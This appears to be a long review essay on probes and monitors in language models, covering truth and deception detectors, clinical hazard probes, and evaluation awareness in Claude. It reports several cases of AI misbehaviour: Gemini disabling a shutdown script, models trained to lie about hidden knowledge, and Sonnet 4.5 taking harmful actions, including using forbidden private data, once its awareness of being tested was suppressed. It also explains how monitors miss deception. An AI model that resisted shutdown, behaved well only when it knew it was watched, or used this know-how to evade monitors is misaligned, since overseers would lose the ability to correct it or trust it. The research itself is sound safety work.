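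In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of control on models trained on text and images. In Chameleon-7B, they removed the direction that separates text from images while the model answered text-only questions. Accuracy on a navigation task fell by 27.6 percentage points, while accuracy on logical expressions rose by 5.6. None of 101 random directions had as selective an effect.

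They then ran the stricter comparison on the model's first eight layers, scoring each direction by the drop in accuracy on spatial tasks minus the drop on symbolic ones. The score was 15.2 points for the text–image direction and averaged −1.9 for directions matched for the amount removed, so the size of the change doesn't explain the effect. The contrast between tasks also helps rule out general damage, which would have lowered accuracy on logic as well. But the text–image direction contains every average difference between text and images, so the controls don't show which of those differences the navigation task depends on.

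A selectivity check can also work within a single prediction, by testing whether an edit changes only the intended quantity. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, did this with a small network that predicts how two objects move and collide. They edited its 192-number hidden state once to change an object's velocity, then let the network predict the next twelve steps on its own. The edited predictions had to follow the motion a simulator gave for the new velocity, and do better than controls with no edit, a random edit or an edit aimed at the wrong target.

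Velocity edits confined to four dimensions passed these tests, including in newly trained copies of the network. A similar attempt to edit position failed the specificity controls. Liu and Chen had trained the main network partly on examples of altered velocities, which may have made velocity unusually easy to edit, so the result is weaker evidence about networks trained only on ordinary motion.

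## A truth probe in a language model and the case for monitors

Truth is one of the properties AI safety researchers most want to read from a language model, because a reliable reading could reveal when the model says something it represents as false. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a truth probe that works almost perfectly and tested which of the features behind its reading also affect the model's answers. They conclude that the geometry of a probe's weights doesn't identify the features the model uses. Their results support this for one simple way of using the weights, but another method based on the probe worked much better.

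### Splitting a truth probe into features

Tiwari and colleagues gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model with about 9 billion parameters, simple statements about cities, inventors, animals and similar subjects, and negated versions of them. They told the model to answer incorrectly, and it replied "True" or "False".

The probe follows Bürger and colleagues' 2024 method. It relates the activations at layer 20 to two properties of each statement, whether it is true and whether it contains a negation, and keeps only the direction for truth. This direction, $w$, separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98, even though the model had instructions to lie.

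An SAE with 16,384 features then rewrote the activations. If $f_i$ is how active feature $i$ is on a given statement and $d_i$ is its direction, the probe's reading is approximately

$$w\cdot h\approx\sum_i f_i\,(w\cdot d_i).$$

The researchers ranked the features by their alignment with the probe, $|w\cdot d_i|$, and separately by the gradient, which measures how much the model's preference for "True" over "False" responds to a tiny change in $f_i$. The two rankings shared 12 of their top 100 features and 22 of their top 200, and their rank correlation was 0.10. The overlap is small, but chance alone would give only 0.6 shared features in the top 100 on average.

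They then ablated sets of features and counted how often the answer changed. Ablating 16 features near the top of both rankings changed 13% of answers, and ablating 54 changed 27%. Ablating "probe-only" features, which ranked highly on alignment but not on the gradient, changed 6%, and ablating random features changed 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the ablations had not simply broken it.

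The table compares the whole probe direction with several sets of 16 features. To find the "probe mask" set, the researchers trained a filter to reproduce the probe's reading from as few features as possible.

| What they removed | Answers changed | Change in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% | Removes it entirely |
| Probe mask | 17.6% | 40% |
| Shared features | 12.1% | 5% |
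| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16% |
| Features with the largest gradients | 5.4% | 6% |
| Random features | 0.8% | 0.2% |

### What the ablations establish

Some of the difference between shared and probe-only features arises because the researchers selected the shared ones partly for their effect on the answer. Selection can't explain all of it, since ablating the features with the largest gradients changed only 5.4% of answers. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while ablation removes all of a feature's activity, and a rarely active feature has little activity to remove. But when the researchers chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, the gap narrowed to 12.2% for shared features against 8.5% for probe-only ones.

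The probe mask is a bigger problem for the claim in the paper's title. The researchers built it without using the model's answers, yet it changed more answers than the shared features and nearly as many as the whole direction. It did better than ranking features by alignment alone because it also took activity into account. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and an activity of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the probe's reading, while one with an alignment of 0.2 and an activity of 10 adds 2. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that the failure is specific to rankings that ignore activity.

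Removing features can still affect the probe's reading and the model's answer differently. Removing the most aligned features changed the reading about three times as much as removing the shared ones, but changed half as many answers. Removing the shared features changed the reading by only 5%, so they probably influence the answer mostly through other directions, which casts doubt on the researchers' claim that these features localise the probe direction's effect.

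Removing the truth direction changed 18.1% of the model's answers, so the model uses it at least to some extent. This differs from the phrase boundaries in BERT's last layer, which a probe could find but the model didn't need. Tiwari and colleagues say they began with a direction that affects behaviour and asked which features carry the effect.

They also report that removing the 16 shared features switched 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, which they take as a sign of causal control. But the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements. If every answer had been equally likely to switch, about 80 of the 90 switches would still have gone from "True" to "False", so most of the imbalance comes from the starting answers.

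Accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%. The model was told to answer incorrectly, so lower accuracy means it followed the instructions more often. These figures imply that at least 70 of the 86 switches to "False" were on true statements. The features may be active on true statements and push the model towards "True", or the model may already have been closer to answering "False" on those statements.

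The experiment provides little evidence about deception in the ordinary sense, because the model was following an instruction, nobody was misled, and it answered "True" 89% of the time. The main results also come from one model, one layer and one SAE. When the researchers tried the method on another model's probe for cheating in computer code, the SAE preserved only 26% of the probe's signal, so its features couldn't explain what the probe was detecting.

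One of their side results applies to probes more generally. They also trained logistic-regression probes, a common kind of linear probe, with different penalties on large weights. Training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%, but the probe with the strongest penalty shared only about 4 of its top 30 features with the probe that had no penalty. So there may be no single set of features that "the truth probe" reads.

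### Why a monitor may only need to predict

A deception monitor has to score deceptive replies higher than honest ones, and it may not matter whether the model's later layers use the same signal. A thermometer doesn't cause a fever, but it is useful because its reading follows the patient's temperature. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) accept this point about monitors in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, writing that a deception feature could be causally important or a "side product" of the deception. For example, a feature that is active on true statements but not false ones would be useful to a lie detector either way.

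Requiring that a model rely on what a probe detects could lead researchers to reject a good monitor. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained one probe on many kinds of truth and lying in Llama-3.3-70B, and it did about as well on each kind as the best probe they had. In a smaller Llama model, they separated a general truth direction from directions specific to one kind, and steered the model with each on 1,024 factual questions. The specific directions raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions may be useful for monitoring but not for steering.

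These effects are tiny. A change of 0.05 multiplies the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by 1.05, and a change of −0.07 multiplies them by 0.93. The general direction also came partly from data on sycophantic lying, where a model changes its answer to agree with the user, and the test questions didn't involve sycophancy. So the steering results are only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the general direction. The probe's accuracy doesn't depend on whether the model uses it.

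The best practical evidence for purely predictive monitors comes from *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). The Google researchers trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe they selected missed 8.6% of short attack requests, the same share as Gemini 2.5 Flash missed when used as a judge. It raised false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary short requests, compared with 0.3% for the judge, but cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Passing the least certain 8% of cases to the judge gave a lower overall error than either method alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. These findings informed the probes that Google now uses in public versions of Gemini.

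This work fits a wider change of approach at Google DeepMind. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described his team's move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team's post *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* recommends choosing a measurable task that stands in for a real safety goal, then trying the simplest methods first. For instance, when Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, the team read the model's written reasoning and changed the prompt to say clearly that shutdown took priority. The model then always complied, so the team didn't need to examine its activations. The post also cites Anthropic's use of simple steering to reduce a model's awareness that it was being tested.

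A result in the same post supports the objection. The team had expected probes built from a few interpretable SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, but they mostly did not. If understanding a probe's inputs doesn't make it more reliable, developers have less reason to seek that understanding.

### Error rates for deception probes

Monitors for deception are less accurate than some early results suggested. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that a linear probe detected at least 96% of deceptive replies while raising false alarms on 1% of ordinary ones. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports a discrepancy in the released code that set the alarm threshold. Correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2%.

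Even with the original figure, most alarms would be false if deception were rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 replies are deceptive. A monitor that detects 73.2% of them and has a 1% false-alarm rate would catch 73 but also flag 999 honest replies, so only about one alarm in 15 would be real. Raising detection to 96% would improve this to about one in 11. Such a monitor could still help choose which replies to check with a slower method.

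Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. Under the "weak hope", a detector is one auditing tool among several and may respond to something that merely correlates with lying, such as general misbehaviour. Under the "strong hope", it supports confident claims about what a model believes, for example that the model almost certainly has no hidden goal. They consider the weak hope plausible and the strong one far from achievable.

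Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors on 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. The results were encouraging for lies that models told because a prompt asked them to, since all four detectors worked better on more capable models.

### When the topic, format or training changes

The objection to the thermometer argument is that a probe may have learned a correlate of deception that stops accompanying it when conditions change. A thermometer works on new patients because body temperature affects every thermometer in the same way, but nobody has shown that deception affects a model's activations that consistently. Probes have also failed after several kinds of change.

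Truth probes can fail when the subject or the reason for lying changes. Ying and colleagues' probes transferred well among five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. But on sycophantic lying their AUROC was about 0.55, close to chance. They did no better when the model was instructed to play a dishonest person, so that telling the truth went against what was expected of it. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on different tasks relied on largely different features, and that combining several probes did not make them generalise reliably.

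Negating a statement can reverse a truth probe's ratings. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on plain factual statements. In layers 4 to 10, the probes were almost perfect on such statements but had an AUROC close to zero on negated ones, which means they nearly always rated false statements as more likely to be true than true ones. They may have learned whether the words in a statement belong together. "Paris" and "France" do, so such a probe would rate "Paris is not in France" as true. In the middle layers, the probes also worked on negated statements. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that success with negation depends more on the language model than on the probe, although it counts any AUROC above 0.5 as a success.

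A deception probe's performance also depends heavily on the prompts used to build it. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the design of the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance. Choosing the best single probe for all kinds of deception raised the average AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best one for each kind raised it by 0.108. However, the researchers picked the probes for each kind after seeing the results.

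Long prompts caused the largest failure in the Gemini study. One type of probe, trained on short prompts, missed 10% of short attack requests but 88% of attacks in very long prompts. Training the same type of probe on long prompts as well reduced the miss rate on very long prompts to 1.3%, but made training 22 times as expensive. Kramár and colleagues also found probe designs that worked well on long prompts after training only on short ones. Neither solution required knowing whether Gemini relied on the signal.

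Changes to the model itself may be the most serious problem for monitors that use truth probes. Ying and colleagues compared Llama models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. In the 70-billion-parameter model, probes trained on other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 before this training and 0.62 after it.

Cooney and colleagues tested a more direct version by training models to keep secrets. One was trained to treat the user as a woman but deny knowing the user's gender. It used feminine forms when asked to translate a sentence into French, but when asked directly, its reply was that it had no information about gender. They built 13 such models from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen and trained new detectors for each model. The table compares the detectors' median scores on these models with their scores on the original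 models, which had been prompted to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest replies, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
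| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

One score isn't enough to judge the probe on the reply. Its balanced accuracy fell almost to chance, but its AUROC was 0.75, so it still tended to score lies higher than honest replies. Part of the problem was therefore the alarm threshold, which the researchers had set using ordinary chat.

The two probes also failed for different reasons. When the original models were prompted, rather than trained, to hide the user's gender, the probe on the answer to "did you lie?" worked well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85. Its later drop probably came from the training. The probe on the reply couldn't detect this kind of lie even without the training; its accuracy was near chance. A separate language model that read the models' written reasoning did best on the trained lies, at 0.82, but it had an advantage because the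 researchers had kept only examples in which the secret appeared in that reasoning.

These results all show that probes can be fragile. They don't show that reliance would have prevented the failures, because the researchers did not test whether signals the model relied on held up better than unused ones under the same changes. The best evidence that reliance helps is the earlier finding by Huang, Tao and colleagues that features with a causal role predicted a language model's correctness better on unfamiliar data. DeepMind's disappointing results with SAE probes don't contradict this, because the model may not have relied on the interpretable features those probes used.

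### When reliance matters for a monitor

Reliance matters little when people can check the monitor's decisions by other means. Experts can usually tell from a request's text whether it asks for help with a cyberattack, so a company can measure the monitor's errors and retrain it when the traffic changes. The post *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* describes probes as highly reasonable for such tasks. Tests should include cases unlike the probe's training data. For example, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) tests lie probes on types of lie left out of their training, including a model's denial that it knows the answer to a harmful question.

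Hidden deception is different because the text may not reveal whether the model is lying. *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* argues that using a probe without understanding the model only postpones the work of establishing that the probe detects the right thing. Smith and colleagues explain that labelled examples are hard to find because a false statement may be a trained reflex, part of a role the model is playing, or something the prompt has led the model to accept as true. Cooney and colleagues found limited evidence that most existing models trained to lie held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. Checking for such a belief is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can build tests only from lies they can already detect another way.

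Without trustworthy examples, users of a monitor need some other reason to expect it to work on new kinds of deception. Smith and colleagues argue that this requires some consistent mechanism. People under interrogation are often stressed when they lie, and an interrogator can detect the stress even though lying doesn't require it. The signal in a model could also be a dependable side effect of deception.

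The case for a monitor can be stronger if the model relies on the feature being monitored. If a model can't deceive without a feature, that feature must be active whenever the model deceives. To test this, researchers would have to ablate the feature rather than steer with it, and check whether the deception stops, including on new topics and after further training. Even then, other parts of the model might take over, as later layers did in the factual-recall experiments.

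This kind of evidence matters most when people take the absence of an alarm as reassurance. An alarm can justify a closer look even if alarms are often false. But a developer who releases a model because a monitor found no deception is assuming that deception would have triggered an alarm. Reliance also matters if the developer wants to use the same direction to make the model more honest.

Researchers could use Tiwari and colleagues' feature sets to help test whether monitors are more robust when they are built on features the model relies on. They could train one probe on features whose removal changes the model's answers and another on equally predictive features whose removal doesn't, then test both on new kinds of falsehood and on a retrained model. If reliance helps, the first probe should lose less accuracy.

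## Clinical hazards that a language model encodes but does not report

A monitor for medical hazards is easier to check than one for deception, because physicians can read the same message and decide whether it calls for action. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, used physicians' judgements to study triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. A probe on a language model's activations separated hazardous from harmless cases almost perfectly, but the model's replies flagged fewer than half of the hazards. Basu and colleagues called this difference a knowledge–action gap and tried four ways to close it.

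The test set had 400 cases. A physician wrote 200 vignettes (short patient descriptions), 132 with a hazard and 68 without. The other 200 were real messages about patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, and only 12 contained a hazard. Three physicians labelled every case. The hazards ranged from anaphylaxis and overdoses to missed prescriptions and breaches of privacy.

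Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, wrote a free-text reply to each case. A program counted a hazard as detected if the reply contained a listed phrase, such as "call 911" or "contact your provider". By this count, Qwen detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45.1%) and raised false alarms on 40 of the 256 harmless cases (15.6%). The probe read activations averaged over the whole input. Its AUROC on held-out cases was 0.982 at layer 23, the best of the 28 layers.

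### The 53-point gap

Basu and colleagues subtract a detection rate of 45.1% from an AUROC of 98.2% and report a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its actions. But AUROC measures ranking across all possible alarm thresholds, while the detection rate is the share of hazards caught at a single threshold. Suppose a system gives every hazard a score of 0.3 and every harmless case 0.1, but sounds an alarm only above 0.5. Its AUROC is 100% and its detection rate is zero, so the same subtraction would give a gap of 100 points even though both numbers come from the same scores.

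A fair comparison would use the probe's detection rate at Qwen's false-alarm rate of 15.6%. Basu and colleagues don't report that figure, but a range for it can be calculated from their other results. The probe classified 96.25% of 400 cases correctly, so it made 15 errors. It therefore detected at least 129 of the 144 hazards (89.6%), even if every error was a missed hazard, and its false-alarm rate was at most 5.9%, even if every error was a false alarm. At Qwen's higher false-alarm rate, the probe's lead in detection is between 44.5 and 54.9 percentage points, so the headline number is about right even though the subtraction used to get it is not valid.

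Much of this lead comes from how the program scored the replies. It searched for "contact your provider", but Qwen often wrote something like "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which is natural because the prompt said a care coordinator had shared the message. When Basu and colleagues used a refined version of the program, Qwen's detection rate rose from 45.1% to 72.9%. If that version only added phrases, false alarms can't have fallen, and the probe's lead is at least 17 points. Another 21 hazards concerned privacy, where the best advice might not mention seeing a doctor.

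The choice of threshold can also produce a large gap, which can be detected without a probe. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, sent only 48% of emergencies to hospital and raised false alarms on about 10% of other cases. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) asked several models for the probability that each of the same patients needed emergency care, and these probabilities had AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99. The researchers then told GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind ChatGPT Health, that a missed emergency was five or ten times as serious as an unnecessary referral. The share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals.

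Yamin and colleagues conclude that much of the failure came from an unstated preference against referring patients. They add that ChatGPT Health still caught fewer emergencies than could be caught using GPT-5-mini's probabilities at the same false-alarm rate. The 64 emergencies in their main data set come from only four vignettes, with 16 variants of each.

An overly strict threshold can't fully explain why Qwen misses hazards. At Qwen's false-alarm rate of 15.6%, a ranking as good as the probe's would catch about 90% or more of them.

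### Four attempts at correction

The first method, concept steering, used a different model, Steerling-8B, whose computation passes through 33,732 named medical concepts that researchers can set by hand. The best result came from switching off the concepts associated with hazards. The second method used a sparse autoencoder at layer 14 of Qwen and held 20 hazard-related features at their average level on detected hazards.

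The other two methods steered Qwen along the difference between its average activations on detected and missed hazards. One steered at layer 22, which Basu and colleagues chose using the logit lens, a technique that converts a layer's activations into word predictions as if it were the last layer. The other steered at layer 23, where the probe had scored best.

| Method | Hazards newly caught | Correct detections lost | Control (caught, lost) |
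|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off hazard concepts, Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | Random concepts: 26, 29 |
| Holding SAE features at hazard levels, layer 14 | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | Random features: 0, 0 |
| Steering at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | None reported |
| Steering at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | None reported |
| Steering at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | Random direction: 7, 7 |
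| Steering at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | Not completed |

The Steerling result provides little evidence about the gap in Qwen. Steerling flagged 35.4% of hazards and 30.5% of harmless cases, so its replies hardly distinguished the two, and nobody had shown with a probe that its activations distinguished them. There is also little reason to expect that switching off hazard concepts would make a model report more hazards, and switching off random concepts did about as well.

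The row of zeros is suspicious because the method replaced the layer's activations with an autoencoder's imperfect copy, which would normally alter at least a few of 144 replies, even with random features. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change, but the edit may never have reached the output.

Strong steering at layer 23 gave the best result, raising the number of detected hazards from 65 to 80, a detection rate of 55.6%. The random control at strength 10 did not finish because it ran out of computing time. At strength 5, steering along a random direction caused a net loss of six detections, while the learned direction produced a net gain of ten. So the learned direction probably has a specific effect.

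However, steering may not be making Qwen respond to hazards specifically. The comparison counts only hazardous cases, so a direction that made the model recommend a doctor to everyone would score perfectly. The researchers also built and tested the direction on the same cases, sorted by the original phrase list. If the refined program only added phrases, Qwen had recommended action in other words in 40 of the 79 "missed" hazards. The direction might therefore partly reflect a difference in wording, such as "your doctor" versus "the patient's doctor". Basu and colleagues argue that the scoring problem doesn't bias their results because it affects steered and unsteered replies equally, but the problem also affected the direction they used for steering.

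### Whether the model or the probe makes the judgement

A probe could score highly even if Qwen does not represent the hazard itself. Qwen might only preserve the details of a case, while the probe, which learned from the physicians' labels, combines them into a judgement. For example, warfarin (a blood thinner) and ibuprofen are dangerous together because they increase the risk of bleeding. Let $x_1$ be 1 if the activations record that the patient takes warfarin and 0 otherwise, and define $x_2$ the same way for ibuprofen. A linear probe that flags a case when $x_1+x_2>1.5$ detects the dangerous combination, even if the network never combines the two facts.

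Several of the results fit this explanation. The probe's AUROC was already 0.964 at layer 0, where activations are still close to the input words, and the next 23 layers added only 0.018. A classifier that used the words alone might do nearly as well, but Basu and colleagues don't report one. (A control task with random labels would test for memorisation, which is a different problem.)

The probe could also use differences in writing between the two sources of text. Physicians' vignettes make up 132 of the 144 hazards, and real messages make up 188 of the 256 harmless cases, so a probe that could only tell vignettes from real messages would have an AUROC of about 0.83. These differences can't explain all of the probe's accuracy, because even if all 15 errors fell on the vignettes, it would still have classified 92.5% of the vignettes correctly, compared with 66% for always answering "hazard".

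Studies of other tasks have made the missing comparison between probes and classifiers that see only the text. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes identified which capabilities a question requires with 94% accuracy, compared with 83–86% for the text classifiers. On questions with misleading wording, accuracy fell to 60% for the probes and 36–39% for the text classifiers, so the activations contained information beyond vocabulary. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) also found that probes were better overall at identifying steps in written reasoning, though the text alone was slightly more informative for one kind of step.

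### Knowledge that doesn't reach the answer

Another possibility is that Qwen does judge the hazard but its reply doesn't depend on that judgement. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) describes a similar pattern. One probe identified the correct answer more often than the models did, and another predicted the models' choices, often with over 90% accuracy. The first probe and the models are both scored on accuracy, so comparing them avoids the problem with the 53 points. But that probe was trained on correct answers, so it too may have computed some of them itself.

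Examining a model's written reasoning avoids that problem because it doesn't require a probe. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) reports that in 3.1% to 9.1% of cancer-care questions, a model's reasoning mentioned the correct next step but its final decision was different. This gap is far smaller than the one Basu and colleagues found, although the models and questions were different and a model can mention a step without judging it correct.

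The corrections may also have failed because they targeted the wrong place. The probe read an average over the whole input, while the steering changed only the last position in a single layer. The layer-23 steering direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.50 with the direction that separates hazards from harmless cases (identical directions would score 1). *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found a direction that perfectly separated real from invented names, but steering along it barely changed whether a model made up facts about them. Rotating it by 15 degrees towards a direction that did control refusals raised the rate of one kind of refusal from 13% to 60%.

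Researchers could test whether Qwen relies on a judgement of danger by writing pairs of cases that differ in one decisive detail, such as whether a patient on warfarin takes ibuprofen or a safer painkiller. They could then swap the hazard component between the two cases, at the positions and layers where the probe finds it, and see whether the advice changes.

### Multiple choice and free text

The required answer format can also hide what a model would otherwise recommend. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, tested this on 60 vignettes with three open models, Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-8B. Each model read the same clinical text with and without an instruction to choose one of four letters, which stood for staying at home, seeing a doctor in a few weeks, seeing one within 24–48 hours, and going to the emergency department.

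Answering in free text raised Gemma 4B's accuracy from 55.0% to 71.7% but lowered Gemma 12B's from 81.7% to 71.7%. Qwen's accuracy also fell, but the drop could be due to chance. When the researchers shuffled which letter went with which recommendation, Gemma 4B's multiple-choice accuracy rose to 69.8%, so its problem was partly the layout of the options.

Probes on the clinical text identified whether a case might need emergency care with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 in both formats. The results had to match across formats, because these models process text from left to right and an instruction at the end can't affect the activations of earlier text. Probes at the end of the prompt, where the model begins its answer, are more informative. In the multiple-choice format, their AUROC was 0.87 for Gemma 4B, 0.84 for Gemma 12B and 0.53 (about chance) for Qwen.

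Basu and colleagues' probe averaged over the whole input, so it could score almost perfectly because of activations at the patient's description, even if little of that information is readable where the reply begins. This is consistent with the information not reaching the answer, but doesn't establish it. Qwen3-8B chose an acceptable option for 62% to 86% of the cases at each level of urgency, so information about urgency must reach its answer in some form. The probe may have missed it because it had only 60 examples and used an autoencoder that reconstructed Qwen's activations with an error of about 34%.

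The drop also doesn't explain why the formats gave different answers, since it was about as large with free text. Ablating directions linked to the multiple-choice format in Gemma 4B, or steering along them, changed at most two of 60 answers. The researchers describe their probes as evidence that urgency is decodable, not that the models use it.

Basu and colleagues used free text, so a forced choice of letter can't account for their gap, but free text creates a different scoring problem. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave six commercial models the four clear emergencies from the ChatGPT Health study. The models missed 17% with the original multiple-choice prompt. When the messages were rewritten in a patient's voice, the models missed 21% if they answered with a letter, but judges scored 50%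 of their free-text replies as misses. In every free-text reply scored as a miss, the model advised the patient to see someone that day, which the judges placed in the 24–48-hour category. Most of these replies made an emergency visit depend on something the patient could check, such as blood sugar. The researchers acknowledge that the models may also have given different advice in each format, so scoring may not explain the whole difference.

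### What a hospital or regulator could infer

A hospital could reasonably consider using the probe to flag messages for staff, as Basu and colleagues also suggest. Like other monitors, the probe could work even if Qwen didn't use the signal. If it caught 90% of hazards with a false-alarm rate of 6%, and 60 of every 1,000 messages were hazardous, as in the Medicaid sample, it would flag 54 real hazards and about 56 harmless messages per 1,000, which staff could probably manage.

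However, the hospital couldn't assume those rates. The probe's 15 errors could include misses on all 12 hazards in the real messages, and Basu and colleagues don't report a separate score for those messages. The hospital would have to test the probe on its own messages, alongside a classifier that needs less computation and reads only the text. It could use the same cases to set the alarm threshold. If missing a hazard is five times as bad as making an unnecessary check, Yamin and colleagues' rule is to act whenever the probability of a hazard exceeds 1/(1 + 5), or about 17%. They found that most models' stated probabilities were poorly calibrated, so they recommend choosing the threshold from locally reviewed cases.

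A probe that reads a single message can't detect a danger the patient hasn't mentioned, whatever its threshold, and it can't ask follow-up questions. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that safe triage depends on asking for missing information, and that tests of automated triage should include incomplete cases.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to notice when they malfunction. Basu and colleagues argue that regulators should ask for evidence that interpretability tools help people detect and correct errors, instead of assuming that they do. Their results support that advice. A probe with an AUROC of 0.98 shows that hazards can be predicted from the model's activations, but not that the model's advice takes the hazards into account or that the developer could correct the advice by editing the activations. The failure of four methods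 on two small models doesn't show that such correction is impossible, either. For a decision about patient safety, it is more useful to know how many hazards the complete system, including any probe and the staff who review its alarms, catches in new messages, and how many false alarms it raises.

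## Evaluation awareness and other internal states in Claude models

Counting the hazards a system catches in tests is useful only if the system behaves the same way in real use. A language model may not, because it can often tell that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) credits the term to Needham and colleagues, who showed in 2025 that leading models could distinguish test transcripts from interactions resembling real use.

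*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) measures two forms of evaluation awareness. Awareness is unprompted when a model mentions a test in its reasoning or output, and prompted when it can tell test data from real data when asked. A model's activations can also differ between tests and real use even when it doesn't mention a test.

Recognising a test is a safety problem if the model's good behaviour relies on that recognition. For example, if a model refuses to commit fraud only because it recognises a test, its results are a poor guide to its behaviour in real use. Recognition does no harm if the model would refuse in any setting.

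Evaluation awareness already makes safety tests hard to interpret. Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo Research tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and could not rule out that the model's low rate of deception was partly due to its awareness of being tested. Simon Willison quotes Anthropic as saying it decided not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on tests of blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime, because the model often wrote that it was in a test.

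### How Anthropic found the representations

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes the first major experiment on whether a model relies on a concept it represents. The main test set contained 100 "honeypots", simulated work situations that tempted the model to do something harmful, such as deleting incriminating files when nobody would notice. These situations closely resembled scenarios Anthropic had used in training.

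The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer and compared its features in an early version of the model and the final one. Several features related to artificial content were much more active on tests of misbehaviour in the final version than in the early one, including four that the researchers labelled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". On the honeypots, they measured activity only on the prompts, so the features could not have been reacting to the model's remarks about a test.

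They also exaggerated what training had changed. Let $s_{\text{old}}$ and $s_{\text{new}}$ be the scores that an earlier model and Sonnet 4.5 give to each possible next word. The researchers generated text from

$$s_{\text{new}}+\alpha\,(s_{\text{new}}-s_{\text{old}}).$$

With $\alpha=1$, this doubles the difference between the two models. The exaggerated model's output mentioned tests more often and earlier, including in a case where Sonnet 4.5's output had not mentioned one.

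### Suppressing evaluation awareness

The researchers then steered Sonnet 4.5 away from 14 directions, one at a time. Ten were SAE features, including the four above. The other four were differences between activations on paired texts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional". They subtracted each direction at every position and chose strengths that had large effects without making the text incoherent.

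| Test | Responses that mention a test, before steering | Misaligned actions, before steering | Misaligned actions, awareness suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0–9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, misaligned actions rose from 0% to 8% only for the most effective directions. Most of the others gave rates of 1–5% or had no effect. Subtracting any of ten random SAE features at the same strength as the chosen ones produced no misaligned actions. If each random feature was tested on all 100 prompts, there were no misaligned actions in about 1,000 responses, so eight or nine in 100 is very unlikely to be due to chance, even for the best of 14 directions.

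In a second experiment, another AI model led Sonnet 4.5 through 50 longer scenarios. Several directions increased bad behaviour, and the strongest effects were clearly larger than those of random features. Sonnet 4.5 mostly went along with harmful instructions and did not pursue harmful goals of its own. In one case, with the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, it used private data marked "do not use" and wrote that it was violating the policy.

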